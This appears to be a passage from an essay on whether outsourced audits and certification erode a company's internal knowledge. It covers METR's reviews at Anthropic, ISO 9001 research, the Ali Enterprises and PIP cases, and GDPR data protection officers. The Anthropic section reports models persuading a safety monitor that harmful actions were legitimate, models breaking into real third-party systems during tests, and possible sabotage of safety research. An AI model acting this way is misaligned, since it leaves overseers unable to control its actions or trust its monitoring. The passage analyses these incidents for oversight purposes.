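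*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents an assessment done for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed no conclusions before publication.

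The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, summarises the findings. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do much harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They didn't trust the report's methods to detect a high risk. They thought the test of covert capabilities was a poor guide to whether a model could evade Anthropic's monitoring, because it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents.

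The internal version also contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and the danger of models sabotaging safety research greater, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of the information it had withheld. They also wanted it to test the whole monitoring system by having people try to beat it, and to add to its list of risks the possibility that AI would corrupt the company's own safety decisions.

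Anthropic's staff had collected those examples, so they knew the facts before METR did. The reviewers added a judgement about what the facts implied, which can be valuable to people who are too close to a system or too invested in it, and Anthropic now has that judgement in writing. Its staff would probably learn more by running the recommended test themselves, because they would see how the monitoring fails. They would learn much less if they hired another firm to run it and then read its summary.

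A separate METR team had far better access. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said this protected information that could help other AI developers move faster.

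Here too, the company already had most of the facts. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's threshold for early warning. Anthropic and METR disagreed about how to describe the same numbers, as Magnum Hunter's executives and the SEC had disagreed about how to describe a staffing problem.

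From October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own risk team, with company hardware and desks. The three arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | What METR's people had | What Anthropic could do about publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or cut any part (it did neither) |
| Research speed-up assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, the private risk report and about fifteen staff interviews | Cut any non-public information (it cut most of what METR found most informative) |
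| Six embedded evaluators, from October 2026 | Roughly the access of Anthropic's risk team, without customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model architecture | No veto, but it may remove information in agreed categories, and decides what belongs in them |

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems. This assumes the developer knows more, so knowledge would move from Anthropic to METR. That is sensible if the purpose is to let the public rely on METR's judgement. The arrangement doesn't oblige METR to teach Anthropic's staff anything, though the staff might well learn from having six expert colleagues ask them questions all day.

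Secrecy also limits one of the main advantages outsiders are supposed to have, their experience of other companies. Anthropic requires METR to isolate the embedded team from the rest of its staff, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. If a member of the isolated team sees Anthropic make a mistake that another company has already fixed, they can draw on what METR knew before the isolation started and on what it publishes, but perhaps can't ask colleagues outside the team.

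### What Anthropic found while preparing

The clearest case of an AI company learning something from an outside assessment happened while the company was preparing material for the assessors, before they had done anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

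Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Somebody noticed that the earlier list was incomplete while working out exactly which transcripts to give METR, so METR's expertise had nothing to do with the discovery. The lender's engineers similarly learned who was missing from their data by trying to say precisely what their test had covered. Anthropic's example is a single, self-reported case, and a careful second search without METR might have found the same thing. But Anthropic had already searched once and published the results, and it is not obvious what else would have prompted a second search.

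All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's staff therefore misunderstood the conditions of the tests they were running, and in one case they took about seven months to find out what had happened.

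SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on chemical and biological weapons. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Staff who have to answer that many questions from specialists will probably find a few they can't answer, but the published account doesn't show whether that happened here.

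METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports went through two rounds. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and published both assessments. Two months later, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of a chapter on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match. The company evidently responded to the reviewers. Its writers may now understand the risk better, or they may have learned which sentences METR will object to.

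### Proposals for regular outside audits

Most proposals for auditing the leading AI companies start from the public's need to trust them, and treat what the company learns as a bonus. The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose would test whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good. A favourable review could therefore show a company that its staff run every test the framework requires, without telling it about a danger the framework has no test for.

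Homewood and colleagues describe several versions of their proposal. In the minimal version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads documents on how the company governs itself, and the company announces that a review took place but delays nothing. In the comprehensive version, experts in the relevant risks also examine technical systems, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. The minimal version would be cheaper but would teach the company very little. The comprehensive version would let outsiders see sensitive systems, and they cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer therefore has good reason to limit what assessors see, although this also limits what it can learn from them.

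Homewood and colleagues also cite research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. If that carries over, some of the benefit comes from the staff's own preparation, regardless of the auditor's skill. But the improvement may only be in the paperwork.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly report on a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organisation. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

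Several of their ideas would help a company keep what its auditors learn. The board and executives would get the full report, even if the public got a summary. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true. The recruitment company, for example, would learn that its audit had expired on the day a customer switched off human review.

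Brundage and colleagues, however, also propose independence rules that would slow this transfer of knowledge. They want cooling-off periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. Hiring an assessor is probably the quickest way for a company to acquire assessors' knowledge, including the tacit part, and a cooling-off period delays that until some of the knowledge is stale. The SOX ban made a similar trade, giving up some of the auditor's knowledge to protect the auditor's judgement. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to look urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

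Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how hard that is. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models and test its safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic has said that a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay for such work, but neither source of money exists yet, so Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The old argument about fees and leniency applies much more to this relationship than to METR's. So does the argument about spillover, because Accenture will test the safeguards while also building up both companies' capabilities.

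Friendship may also make an assessor more lenient. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the independence rules for accountants, and adds that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. The October review was fairly harsh, which is some evidence against leniency, but Anthropic held a veto over that review, so the public would not necessarily have seen a harsher one.

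The same social ties probably help people share knowledge, because people explain more to someone they trust. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the embedded team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. AI companies don't yet make standardised claims, of the kind an auditor could cleanly verify, about the risk of losing control of their systems. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests might only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. The SEC could penalise Magnum Hunter's consultant because the law defined a material weakness, and the consultant's own notes met the definition. If an assessor describes a worrying pattern in an AI model but rates the risk as low,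 regulators and the developer's own staff don't yet have a comparable definition to check the rating against.

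## Is outsourcing to blame, or the motive for getting certified?

Companies have been buying help with ISO certification since the late 1980s, so researchers have had decades to study what companies retain after the consultants and auditors leave. Most of this research covers ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which a chair factory might use to show that it makes chairs consistently. Few of the companies studied make anything that changes as much as an AI model. Like AI developers today, though, they often bought this help because a customer wanted to see a certificate.

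### From consultant to certificate

Suppose the recruitment company wants an ISO certificate for the way it manages AI. It first compares its practices with the standard's requirements, and somebody writes the missing policies and procedures. The staff follow them for a few months and keep records, because an auditor needs something to inspect. The company must then audit itself, and its top managers must review the results. After that, a certification body sends its own auditors, who typically read the documents first and then visit to question staff and sample the records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter surveillance visits in between.

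Most countries have one accreditation body that checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which linked these national bodies, closed on 1 January 2026, according to a notice now at the top of its *Study into the value of ISO 9001* (2017). Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has replaced the IAF.

A consultant can do almost everything before the certifier arrives. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists preparing policies, writing procedures, training staff and conducting internal audits among the tasks. The best figures on how much companies hand over come from UNIDO's *ISO 9001* (2012), in which the UN's industrial development agency surveyed 604 certified companies in Asia, mostly in manufacturing and construction. *Should You Use an ISO 9001 Consultant?* (2020), a review of such surveys by the trade group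 9001 Council, puts the share that hired a consultant at 81%. Of those companies, 22% had the consultant write their quality manual, 15% had the consultant carry out their internal audits, and 6% had the consultant do the management review, which the standard reserves for top management.

A company can adopt a standard manual without changing its real procedures. Suppose the consultant's manual requires an "AI governance committee" to approve every change to the recruitment tool. In practice, two engineers check each other's changes, and one of them always tries a few two-column CVs because of an old complaint. The engineers keep working this way, and before each audit somebody writes up the committee's minutes. Nobody has yet written down the real procedure or the reason for the two-column test. If the consultant also does the internal audit, they will find nothing wrong, because the minutes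 will match the manual.

A better consultant would have watched the engineers for a few days and written down what they do, which the engineers had never done themselves. *ISO 9000, Consultants and paradoxes* (Vasconcelos and Vasconcelos, 2003) provides some evidence on which kind of consultant is more common, based on the answers of 15 French consulting firms that specialised in quality. Most of the consultants concentrated on bringing the client's formal structure into line with the standard, then inspected the client repeatedly to rehearse the audit. This approach only makes sense if companies work the way their documents describe. Some consultants also offered pre-written manuals that they could easily adapt to any client.

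### Measuring whether a company uses its own procedures

Most research on ISO 9001 compares companies that have the certificate with companies that don't. Tarí, Molina-Azorín and colleagues (2020) found 890 articles in their literature search for *Internalization of Quality Management Standards*, but only 26 looked at how thoroughly companies had adopted the standard.

Researchers usually measure internalisation with a questionnaire. Naveh and Marcus surveyed 924 companies in the United States and Canada. *A Review of the Literature to Understand Diversity in ISO 9001 Adoption* (Dick, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Tarí, 2013) lists the three questions Naveh and Marcus used, which were whether the standard had become part of the regular routine, whether staff used the documents in daily practice, and whether the company prepared for outside audits at the last minute. Companies that used the standard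 daily, and as a prompt for further change, had better operating results. Other researchers ask about training, or how often the company updates its procedures. Tarí and colleagues complain that no two groups measure quite the same thing, and suggest ten standard questions about daily practice and continuous improvement.

None of these questions measures what anyone understands, since an employee may follow a good procedure every day without knowing the reason for it. A 2014 study by Ataseven, Prajogo and Nair comes closest to measuring knowledge. Tarí and colleagues report that, in this study, deeper use of ISO 9001 was associated with more "human capital" (roughly, what the staff know) and "organisational capital" (roughly, what the company has built into its systems and routines).

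The answers also usually come from managers who run the quality system. Dick and colleagues warn that such managers tend to credit the certificate with improvements that had other causes. A cheerful manager who answers every question will probably give high marks to the company's motives, its daily use of the standard and its results, so the three will appear related even if they aren't. In a similar case, UNIDO's respondents rated their top managers as committed to the standard, but people at the seminars where UNIDO presented its findings suggested that those managers had helped to fill in the forms.

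In *Internalization of ISO 9000*, Heras-Saizarbitoria (2011) studied eight Spanish organisations that had long held certificates, interviewing 65 general managers, middle managers and ordinary employees, observing people at work and reading 240 documents. Organisations with the same certificate had adopted the standard in quite different ways. Heras-Saizarbitoria proposed several signs of real adoption, including that middle managers are involved and that employees take an active part in audits. Outsourcing can weaken the second sign, since employees do less in an internal audit if a consultant designs it, carries it out and writes it up.

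In Québec, Olivier Boiral interviewed 47 managers, quality specialists and employees away from their workplaces. Some were enthusiastic about the standard, some went through the motions, and some rejected it. In a later study with 60 interviews, Boiral compared certification to a predictable exam that people cram for and cheat on. People may well say such things more freely when their employer isn't present.

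### What goes with deeper use

Researchers have tested motive more than any other explanation. They call a motive "internal" if the company wants better products or processes and "external" if it wants to please customers or improve its image. According to Dick and colleagues, a survey of 872 Canadian firms found better results when internal needs drove the decision. A survey of 441 Taiwanese firms found that external pressure led to deeper use partly through internal motives, meaning that managers who began because of a customer sometimes came to want the improvement for its own sake. These findings roughly fit the view that motive is to blame.

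*Internalization of ISO 9001* (Allur, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Casadesús, 2014) surveyed the same 110 Spanish organisations, all early adopters of the standard, in 1999 and again in 2011. Those with internal motives for adopting it did not use it more deeply in their daily work or benefit more from it. Companies that used it more deeply did benefit more in the long run, whatever their motive. This is one of the few studies to follow companies over time, so it deserves more weight than a one-off survey. But with a sample of only 110, a modest true correlation of 0.2 between motive and daily use would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time. The result therefore counts against motive as the main explanation, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

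Customers also seem to affect whether companies follow the standard. In a survey of 170 Chinese companies, which Dick and colleagues also review, Christmann and Taylor found that companies were more likely to put the standard into practice when customers cared about it, checked on them and might punish them for ignoring it. This suggests that a company that seeks a certificate purely to please a customer may still use the procedures if the customer keeps checking, though many customers don't. *Client perceived value within ISO 9000 consultancy projects* (1999) describes small firms that need the certificate to trade at all, and so think of quality only in terms of the cheapest way to get certified.

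The part that managers play is easiest to see in *To the letter vs the spirit* (Heggen, Sridharan and Subramaniam, 2018), which compares two Australian forestry companies it calls Hardwood and Softwood. Each had about 5% of the market and the same three environmental certificates. Auditors had found minor faults at both, and a customer comparing the audit reports would have had little reason to prefer either.

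Hardwood and Softwood were very different internally. Hardwood's founder wanted the company to look environmentally conscious, and later owners kept the certificates because customers asked for them. One regional manager had no environmental budget and paid for the work out of operating funds. The environmental officer had inherited the title along with another job and had never seen a description of the role. Employees could comment on new procedures but mostly just ticked the box. After years of amendments following audits, one district forester found it hard to work out who ran which part of the system. Softwood, in contrast, had built environmental care into its business strategy, and people at all levels used its controls to learn and improve.

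Hardwood's own employees ran its system, so its decoupling can't be blamed on a consultant. But the company had also changed owners and restructured, and its interviewees had worked there for fewer years on average than Softwood's. Some of the confusion may have arisen because the people who designed the system had left.

Managers can also choose which rules to ignore. Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, studied 21 certified organisations in Bulgaria and found what they call targeted noncompliance. Managers formally adopted the rules on top management's commitment and on documentation, obtained a certificate, and then left some of those rules unused. The researchers have some sympathy for the managers and think ISO should make the standard more flexible. That is a fair point, because a manager may drop a rule because it doesn't suit the company, rather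 than out of laziness. Dropping a rule for that reason needn't involve any loss of knowledge, and may even require some knowledge.

A company's motives can also change during certification. Vasconcelos and Vasconcelos followed a European computer maker, which they call Ox, after it lost up to a billion dollars in 1993. Its new managers sincerely wanted to use ISO 9000 to reorganise how the company produced software. Engineers who had spent decades on the old systems resisted, and Ox gave up on the deeper changes and settled for the certificate. A survey of Ox's motives at the start would have missed this change.

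### Do consultants make it worse?

Tarí and colleagues list leadership, training, a culture of quality and frequent customer audits among the drivers of deeper use. They don't list consultants, and most studies of internalisation seem not to have covered them.

The most direct attempt to answer this is a Spanish study by Marimon, Casadesús and Heras, *La consultoría en España*. They asked whether consultants got their clients to take in the eight principles behind ISO 9000, such as basing decisions on facts and managing related processes as one system. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine, consultants didn't make it easier for clients to grasp the spirit of the standard, but the researchers couldn't show that they made it harder either. Consultants passed on the habit of continuous improvement fairly well, but were worst at getting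 clients to understand how their processes fit together. Clients often complained that the consultant's involvement was too short and superficial to have a lasting effect. Clients whose consultants did pass on the principles reported more benefit.

The kind of consultant may matter more than whether a company uses one. The 9001 Council distinguishes "hands-on" consultants, who write most of the documents and run the project, from "hands-off" ones, who start the client off and then guide it. The group describes a survey of 305 companies in northern Portugal and Galicia, in which companies with hands-on consultants were the most satisfied with the resulting system. It also polled 39 small and medium-sized American companies, of which 72% had used a consultant. Clients liked hands-on consultants better during the project, because those consultants did most of the work, but less after they left.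 Some managers and employees then struggled to run a system they had not built. The chief executive of a small IT firm complained that the manual was "too hard to follow" and written in a style that could have suited any company.

This is about as close as the ISO research gets to showing that companies lose internal knowledge, and it is weak evidence. Only about 28 of the American companies had hired a consultant, and the results rest on those companies' opinions of the consultant. The companies may also have lost no knowledge, since they had no such system before the consultant arrived.

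Some evidence points the other way. Chountalas, Magoutas and Zografaki (2019), in *The heterogeneous implementation of ISO 9001 in service-oriented organizations*, studied five Greek service organisations through interviews with managers and employees, documents and visits. Some had adopted the standard thoroughly and some superficially, depending on their motives, their experience with such systems, their view of quality and their willingness to change. But even superficial adoption could set off moderately useful changes throughout an organisation. If the recruitment company has never had a written rule about who may change the model, adopting one from a template may start an argument the company needed to have. The organisations that followed the standard strictly also had difficulties, particularly in getting people to prevent problems and in keeping some flexibility.

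UNIDO's respondents generally agreed that implementing the standard had given them a much better understanding of their own processes. Most of them had used consultants, so consultants evidently don't stop companies from feeling they have learned something. To check, UNIDO sent experienced quality professionals to certified companies, and they rated 92% of the companies they visited acceptable or better. But only 46% of the companies UNIDO approached agreed to a visit, and some of the others may have refused because their systems were poor.

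The visitors were unconvinced by the control of production at about 5% of companies, and by the efforts to find out why things went wrong and stop them from happening again at about 17%. A company can apparently learn to follow a procedure well before it learns to explain a failure, and an AI developer needs to be able to explain failures at least as much.

### The comparison that nobody seems to have made

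To tell whether outsourcing or motive is to blame, a study would have to compare companies that have similar motives but differ in whether they used a consultant. Neither Tarí and colleagues nor Dick and colleagues describe any study they reviewed as doing this. An invented example shows why this comparison matters. Suppose 1,000 certified companies used a consultant and 1,000 didn't, and companies that only want the certificate are more likely to use a consultant. The table shows the share of companies that use their procedures daily, first if only motive makes a difference and then if only the consultant does.

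| Companies | Number | Daily use if only motive matters | Daily use if only the consultant matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultant, want to improve | 200 | 60% | 28% |
| Consultant, want the certificate | 800 | 20% | 28% |
| No consultant, want to improve | 700 | 60% | 48% |
| No consultant, want the certificate | 300 | 20% | 48% |
| All with a consultant | 1,000 | 28% | 28% |
| All without a consultant | 1,000 | 48% | 48% |

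From the last two rows alone, a researcher could see that companies with consultants do 20 points worse, but not whether the consultants caused the difference. Banning consultants would help a great deal if they caused it, but would otherwise do nothing.

*A study of the ISO 9000 certification process* (Marimon Viadiu and Cristóbal Fransi, 2005) covers Catalan companies that all obtained their certificates with a consultant's help between 1997 and 1999. The companies that saw the certificate as a step towards better management generally benefited most, while the sceptical ones were more likely to think poorly of the consultant. Outsourcing was roughly constant across the companies, yet attitude still went with results, which supports the motive view. The study can't show how the same companies would have done without a consultant, and the enthusiastic ones might have learned even more.

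Company size is another complication. In UNIDO's survey, smaller companies used consultants more, and the visitors rated those companies lower. Good companies may also be more likely to seek certification. *Attribution testing* (Dick, Heras and Casadesús, 2006) examined this problem for the claim that ISO 9000 improves business results. Similarly, a company might hire a consultant because it knows that its procedures are a mess.

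Nobody can say how much a consultant adds or removes for a company of a given size and motive, and the effect may well differ between companies. A company that only wants the certificate would have copied a template anyway, so it has little to lose by paying somebody to do the copying. A company that wants to learn could lose the most, because its staff would have learned something by working out the procedures themselves. If so, motive and outsourcing would both matter, and good intentions could not be relied on to protect a company from the effects of outsourcing. Nobody has shown whether buying the paperwork gradually turns a company that wants to learn into one that only wants the certificate. Asking managers years later why they sought certification is a poor way to find out, since their answers may have changed along with the company.

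### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows had bars. The factory mainly made clothes for KiK, a German discount chain. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local company had done the inspection on RINA's behalf.

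A Pakistani court found in 2020 that the fire was arson connected with an extortion demand. The certifier could hardly have predicted that, but an inspection of a clothing factory should establish whether people can get out during a fire, however it starts.

The case shows that a company could get a safety certificate despite obvious dangers, and that a certificate could be worthless even when it was only three weeks old. It doesn't show that buying the certificate made the factory's managers ignorant. They presumably knew which doors they kept locked, and the workers certainly knew about the bars. But the managers may never have worked out what would happen to hundreds of people behind those doors in a fire. An honest inspector could have made them think about it, so the bad inspection was a missed chance to learn, though the managers may not have been interested.

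As with the Nimrod, one disaster can't show how common the problem is. SA8000 also isn't an ISO standard, although it works similarly.

### PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants and sold them around the world. For years it filled many of them with a cheaper silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was PIP's notified body, responsible for assessing its quality system so that it could sell the implants in Europe. After reports that an unusually high number of implants had ruptured, inspectors from the French medicines regulator discovered the unapproved silicone in March 2010. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

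PIP's staff hid the evidence whenever the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, came. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved silicone for the implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to test products, examine business records or visit unannounced, though it must act if it has evidence that a product may not comply.

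PIP's decoupling was fraud. Management knew exactly how the official procedure differed from the real one, since hiding the difference took planning. The certifier didn't know. The case is therefore evidence that a certificate can be a bad guide to a company's practices, but not that outsourcing erodes its internal knowledge. If anything, it supports the view that the motive for getting certified is to blame, because PIP's own employees produced the false records.

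However, PIP may have known exactly what was in its implants but had a poor understanding of how they would behave in a patient's body over ten years. A company that is hiding an ingredient can't easily ask outside experts to study it, and a finding that the ingredient was dangerous would have been very inconvenient for PIP. An AI developer that concealed where its training data came from would have a similar difficulty.

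### ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard

ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Besides the usual internal audits and management reviews, it requires a company to assess how its AI systems affect people. It doesn't set a minimum score for models, so the recruitment company could be certified with an impact ratio of 0.6 for women, provided it had a process for noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

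This makes internalisation a more pressing question than it is for a chair factory. If a factory ignores its quality manual, customers will eventually find out because the chairs will wobble. The recruitment company's customers can't see the applicants that the tool wrongly rejected, so they may never learn whether the company's risk process is real.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and sets requirements for certifiers, such as what their auditors need to know about AI. Schellman, an American audit firm, certified a few of Amazon Web Services' AI services in November 2024 and certified Anthropic in January 2025. Microsoft and Google also hold certificates for some of their products. Companies like these have many compliance staff and can write their own procedures. In UNIDO's survey, nearly all the small companies used consultants, so the small AI developers who get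 certified later will probably use manuals written by consultants.

Even at a large developer, the certificate is weak evidence of what staff know. Anthropic had been certified for a year when the January 2026 break-in happened, and the company took about seven months to discover the break-in. This doesn't prove the certificate was meaningless, because an auditor samples a management system and doesn't search millions of test transcripts. But a customer can't read the certificate as a promise that the developer will notice such incidents quickly.

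Nobody seems to have published a measurement of internalisation among companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and it may take a while. The environmental standard ISO 14001 came out in 1996, and Tarí and colleagues still found too little research on its daily use in 2020. Some research did exist, as Testa, Boiral and Iraldo had collected 232 questionnaires on what determines internalisation for *Internalization of Environmental Practices and Institutional Complexity* (2018).

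Researchers could start with existing methods by putting Naveh and Marcus's three questions to engineers at certified AI developers and, separately, to the managers responsible for the certificate, then comparing the answers. They should also ask who wrote the procedures and why the company wanted the certificate, which would allow the comparison that the ISO 9001 researchers never made. To test knowledge more directly, they could ask when the risk assessment last changed something about the model, and what it changed. An engineer at the recruitment company who cites the two-column CVs is using the process, regardless of who wrote the manual.

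## Do rules that keep a company responsible also keep the knowledge inside?

Certification is mostly voluntary, so a company that learns little from it has broken no rule. Lawmakers can go further and hold a company responsible for work it pays others to do. A company that could be fined for its consultant's mistakes has a reason to find out what the consultant did. The GDPR has worked this way since May 2018, long enough to see the effects, and there is a large market in privacy consultants, templates and software.

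### What a company can buy under the GDPR

The GDPR's main duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If the recruitment company trains its tool on applicants' CVs for its own purposes, it is a controller of that data. It must be able to show that it complies, and it keeps that responsibility even if it hires a consultant. For the most serious breaches, a regulator can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

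The company can get almost everything else from outside, including its data protection officer. European regulators' guidelines let an outsider carry out an impact assessment, as long as the controller remains accountable for it, and several regulators offer free templates. Website owners can rent the pop-up that asks visitors for consent.

The GDPR's requirement for expert knowledge of data protection law and practice applies to the DPO, so a company can satisfy it by hiring a contractor who has never met its engineers. However, the regulators' guidelines add that a DPO should understand the organisation and its use of data, and the GDPR requires the company to involve the DPO early in anything that affects personal data.

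How well an outside DPO can do this depends partly on how many clients they have. One who works 1,800 hours a year for 60 clients has 30 hours for each, or two and a half hours a month. That is enough to read an impact assessment and ask good questions about it. It is probably not enough to discover that the engineers have started training the tool on rejected applicants' CVs, unless somebody mentions it. But the DPO may have seen the same mistake at ten other clients.

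### What regulators found out about DPOs

In 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, coordinated an investigation by 25 national authorities into whether DPOs had the position that the GDPR requires and the resources to do the job (DLA Piper, 2024). The authorities received more than 17,000 replies.

In the European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action. Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), most data protection officers (DPOs) said they had the necessary skills, received regular training, and were consulted in most cases. But the report also described organisations that had no DPO although the law required one, and DPOs who had too little time or money, lacked expertise, or never reported to top management.

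The replies are some evidence that an accountability rule can give a company access to a knowledgeable person. They are weaker evidence that the person is competent, since many DPOs were in effect assessing their own work. They also don't cover what the other staff understood, which matters more for an AI developer. An engineer who can consult a competent DPO might learn a lot about privacy or might stop thinking about it.

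Regulators have punished companies over their data protection officers (DPOs) mostly for conflicts of interest. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a telecoms company €50,000 because its DPO also ran compliance, risk management and internal audit. Berlin's regulator fined an online retail company €525,000 in 2022 because its DPO also managed two firms that handled data for it, and so was supervising decisions he or she had made. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a DPO can't hold another job that involves deciding why or how the organisation uses personal data.

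That rule is sensible, but it excludes many of the people who know the most. At a company of eight, almost everyone who understands the recruitment tool helps decide what data it uses, so if the company needs a DPO, it will probably have to hire an outsider, even if it would prefer to develop the expertise itself. The US ban on combining internal and external audit has a similar drawback.

Luxembourg's regulator came closer to addressing knowledge in 2021, when it issued several small fines after auditing a sample of organisations. In some cases, the organisation hadn't properly involved its DPO in data protection matters. A DPO can't know what a new project does if nobody tells them about it. But the regulator was checking meetings and reporting lines, so an organisation could fix the fault by inviting the DPO to more meetings.

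### Consent tools: the rented pop-up

The consent pop-up is the compliance product that outsiders can inspect most easily, because it is on the public web. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues searched the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK, found 680 that used one of the five leading vendors' tools, and used software to record how each pop-up worked. They then checked whether each pop-up met three minimum conditions drawn from European law: visitors consented by a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance.

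Only about 80 of the 680 pop-ups (11.8%) passed. In the researchers' experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. So a small design choice, which a customer might make in a settings menu or leave at its default, had a large effect on whether visitors really agreed.

Nouwens and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2025, covering about 254,000 websites in 31 countries. About 67% had a consent pop-up, and only 15% of those met the minimum conditions. Most of the others failed because they had no reject option. The earlier figure of 11.8% came from a different set of websites, so the increase isn't good evidence of improvement. The researchers found little sign that regulators' guidance and fines had made a difference.

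They also found that the choice of pop-up vendor explained 18% of the variation in compliance. That is a substantial share for one purchasing decision, and it fits Waldman's argument that a vendor's design can become the customer's interpretation of the law. Most of the variation is due to other factors, probably including how each website set up its tool.

Some of these failures may be deliberate. A website funded by advertising earns more when visitors consent, and its managers may know exactly why the reject button is hard to find. Their motive explains the failure better than their reliance on a supplier does. A small charity that installed the same tool and kept the default settings is a better example of a customer who bought compliance and doesn't know that it failed. The researchers' software would record identical pop-ups for both.

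### One framework, thousands of customers

Many consent tools use the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a voluntary standard for collecting consent and passing it on to advertisers. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, runs the framework. When a visitor makes a choice in the pop-up, the tool encodes it as a string of characters. Advertising companies read the string when they bid to show that visitor an advertisement, in an automated auction that lasts a fraction of a second.

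On 2 February 2022 the Belgian privacy regulator decided that the framework broke the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a plan to fix the violations. The other European regulators concerned endorsed the decision, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court referred two questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU court answered in March 2024 that the string can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for it.

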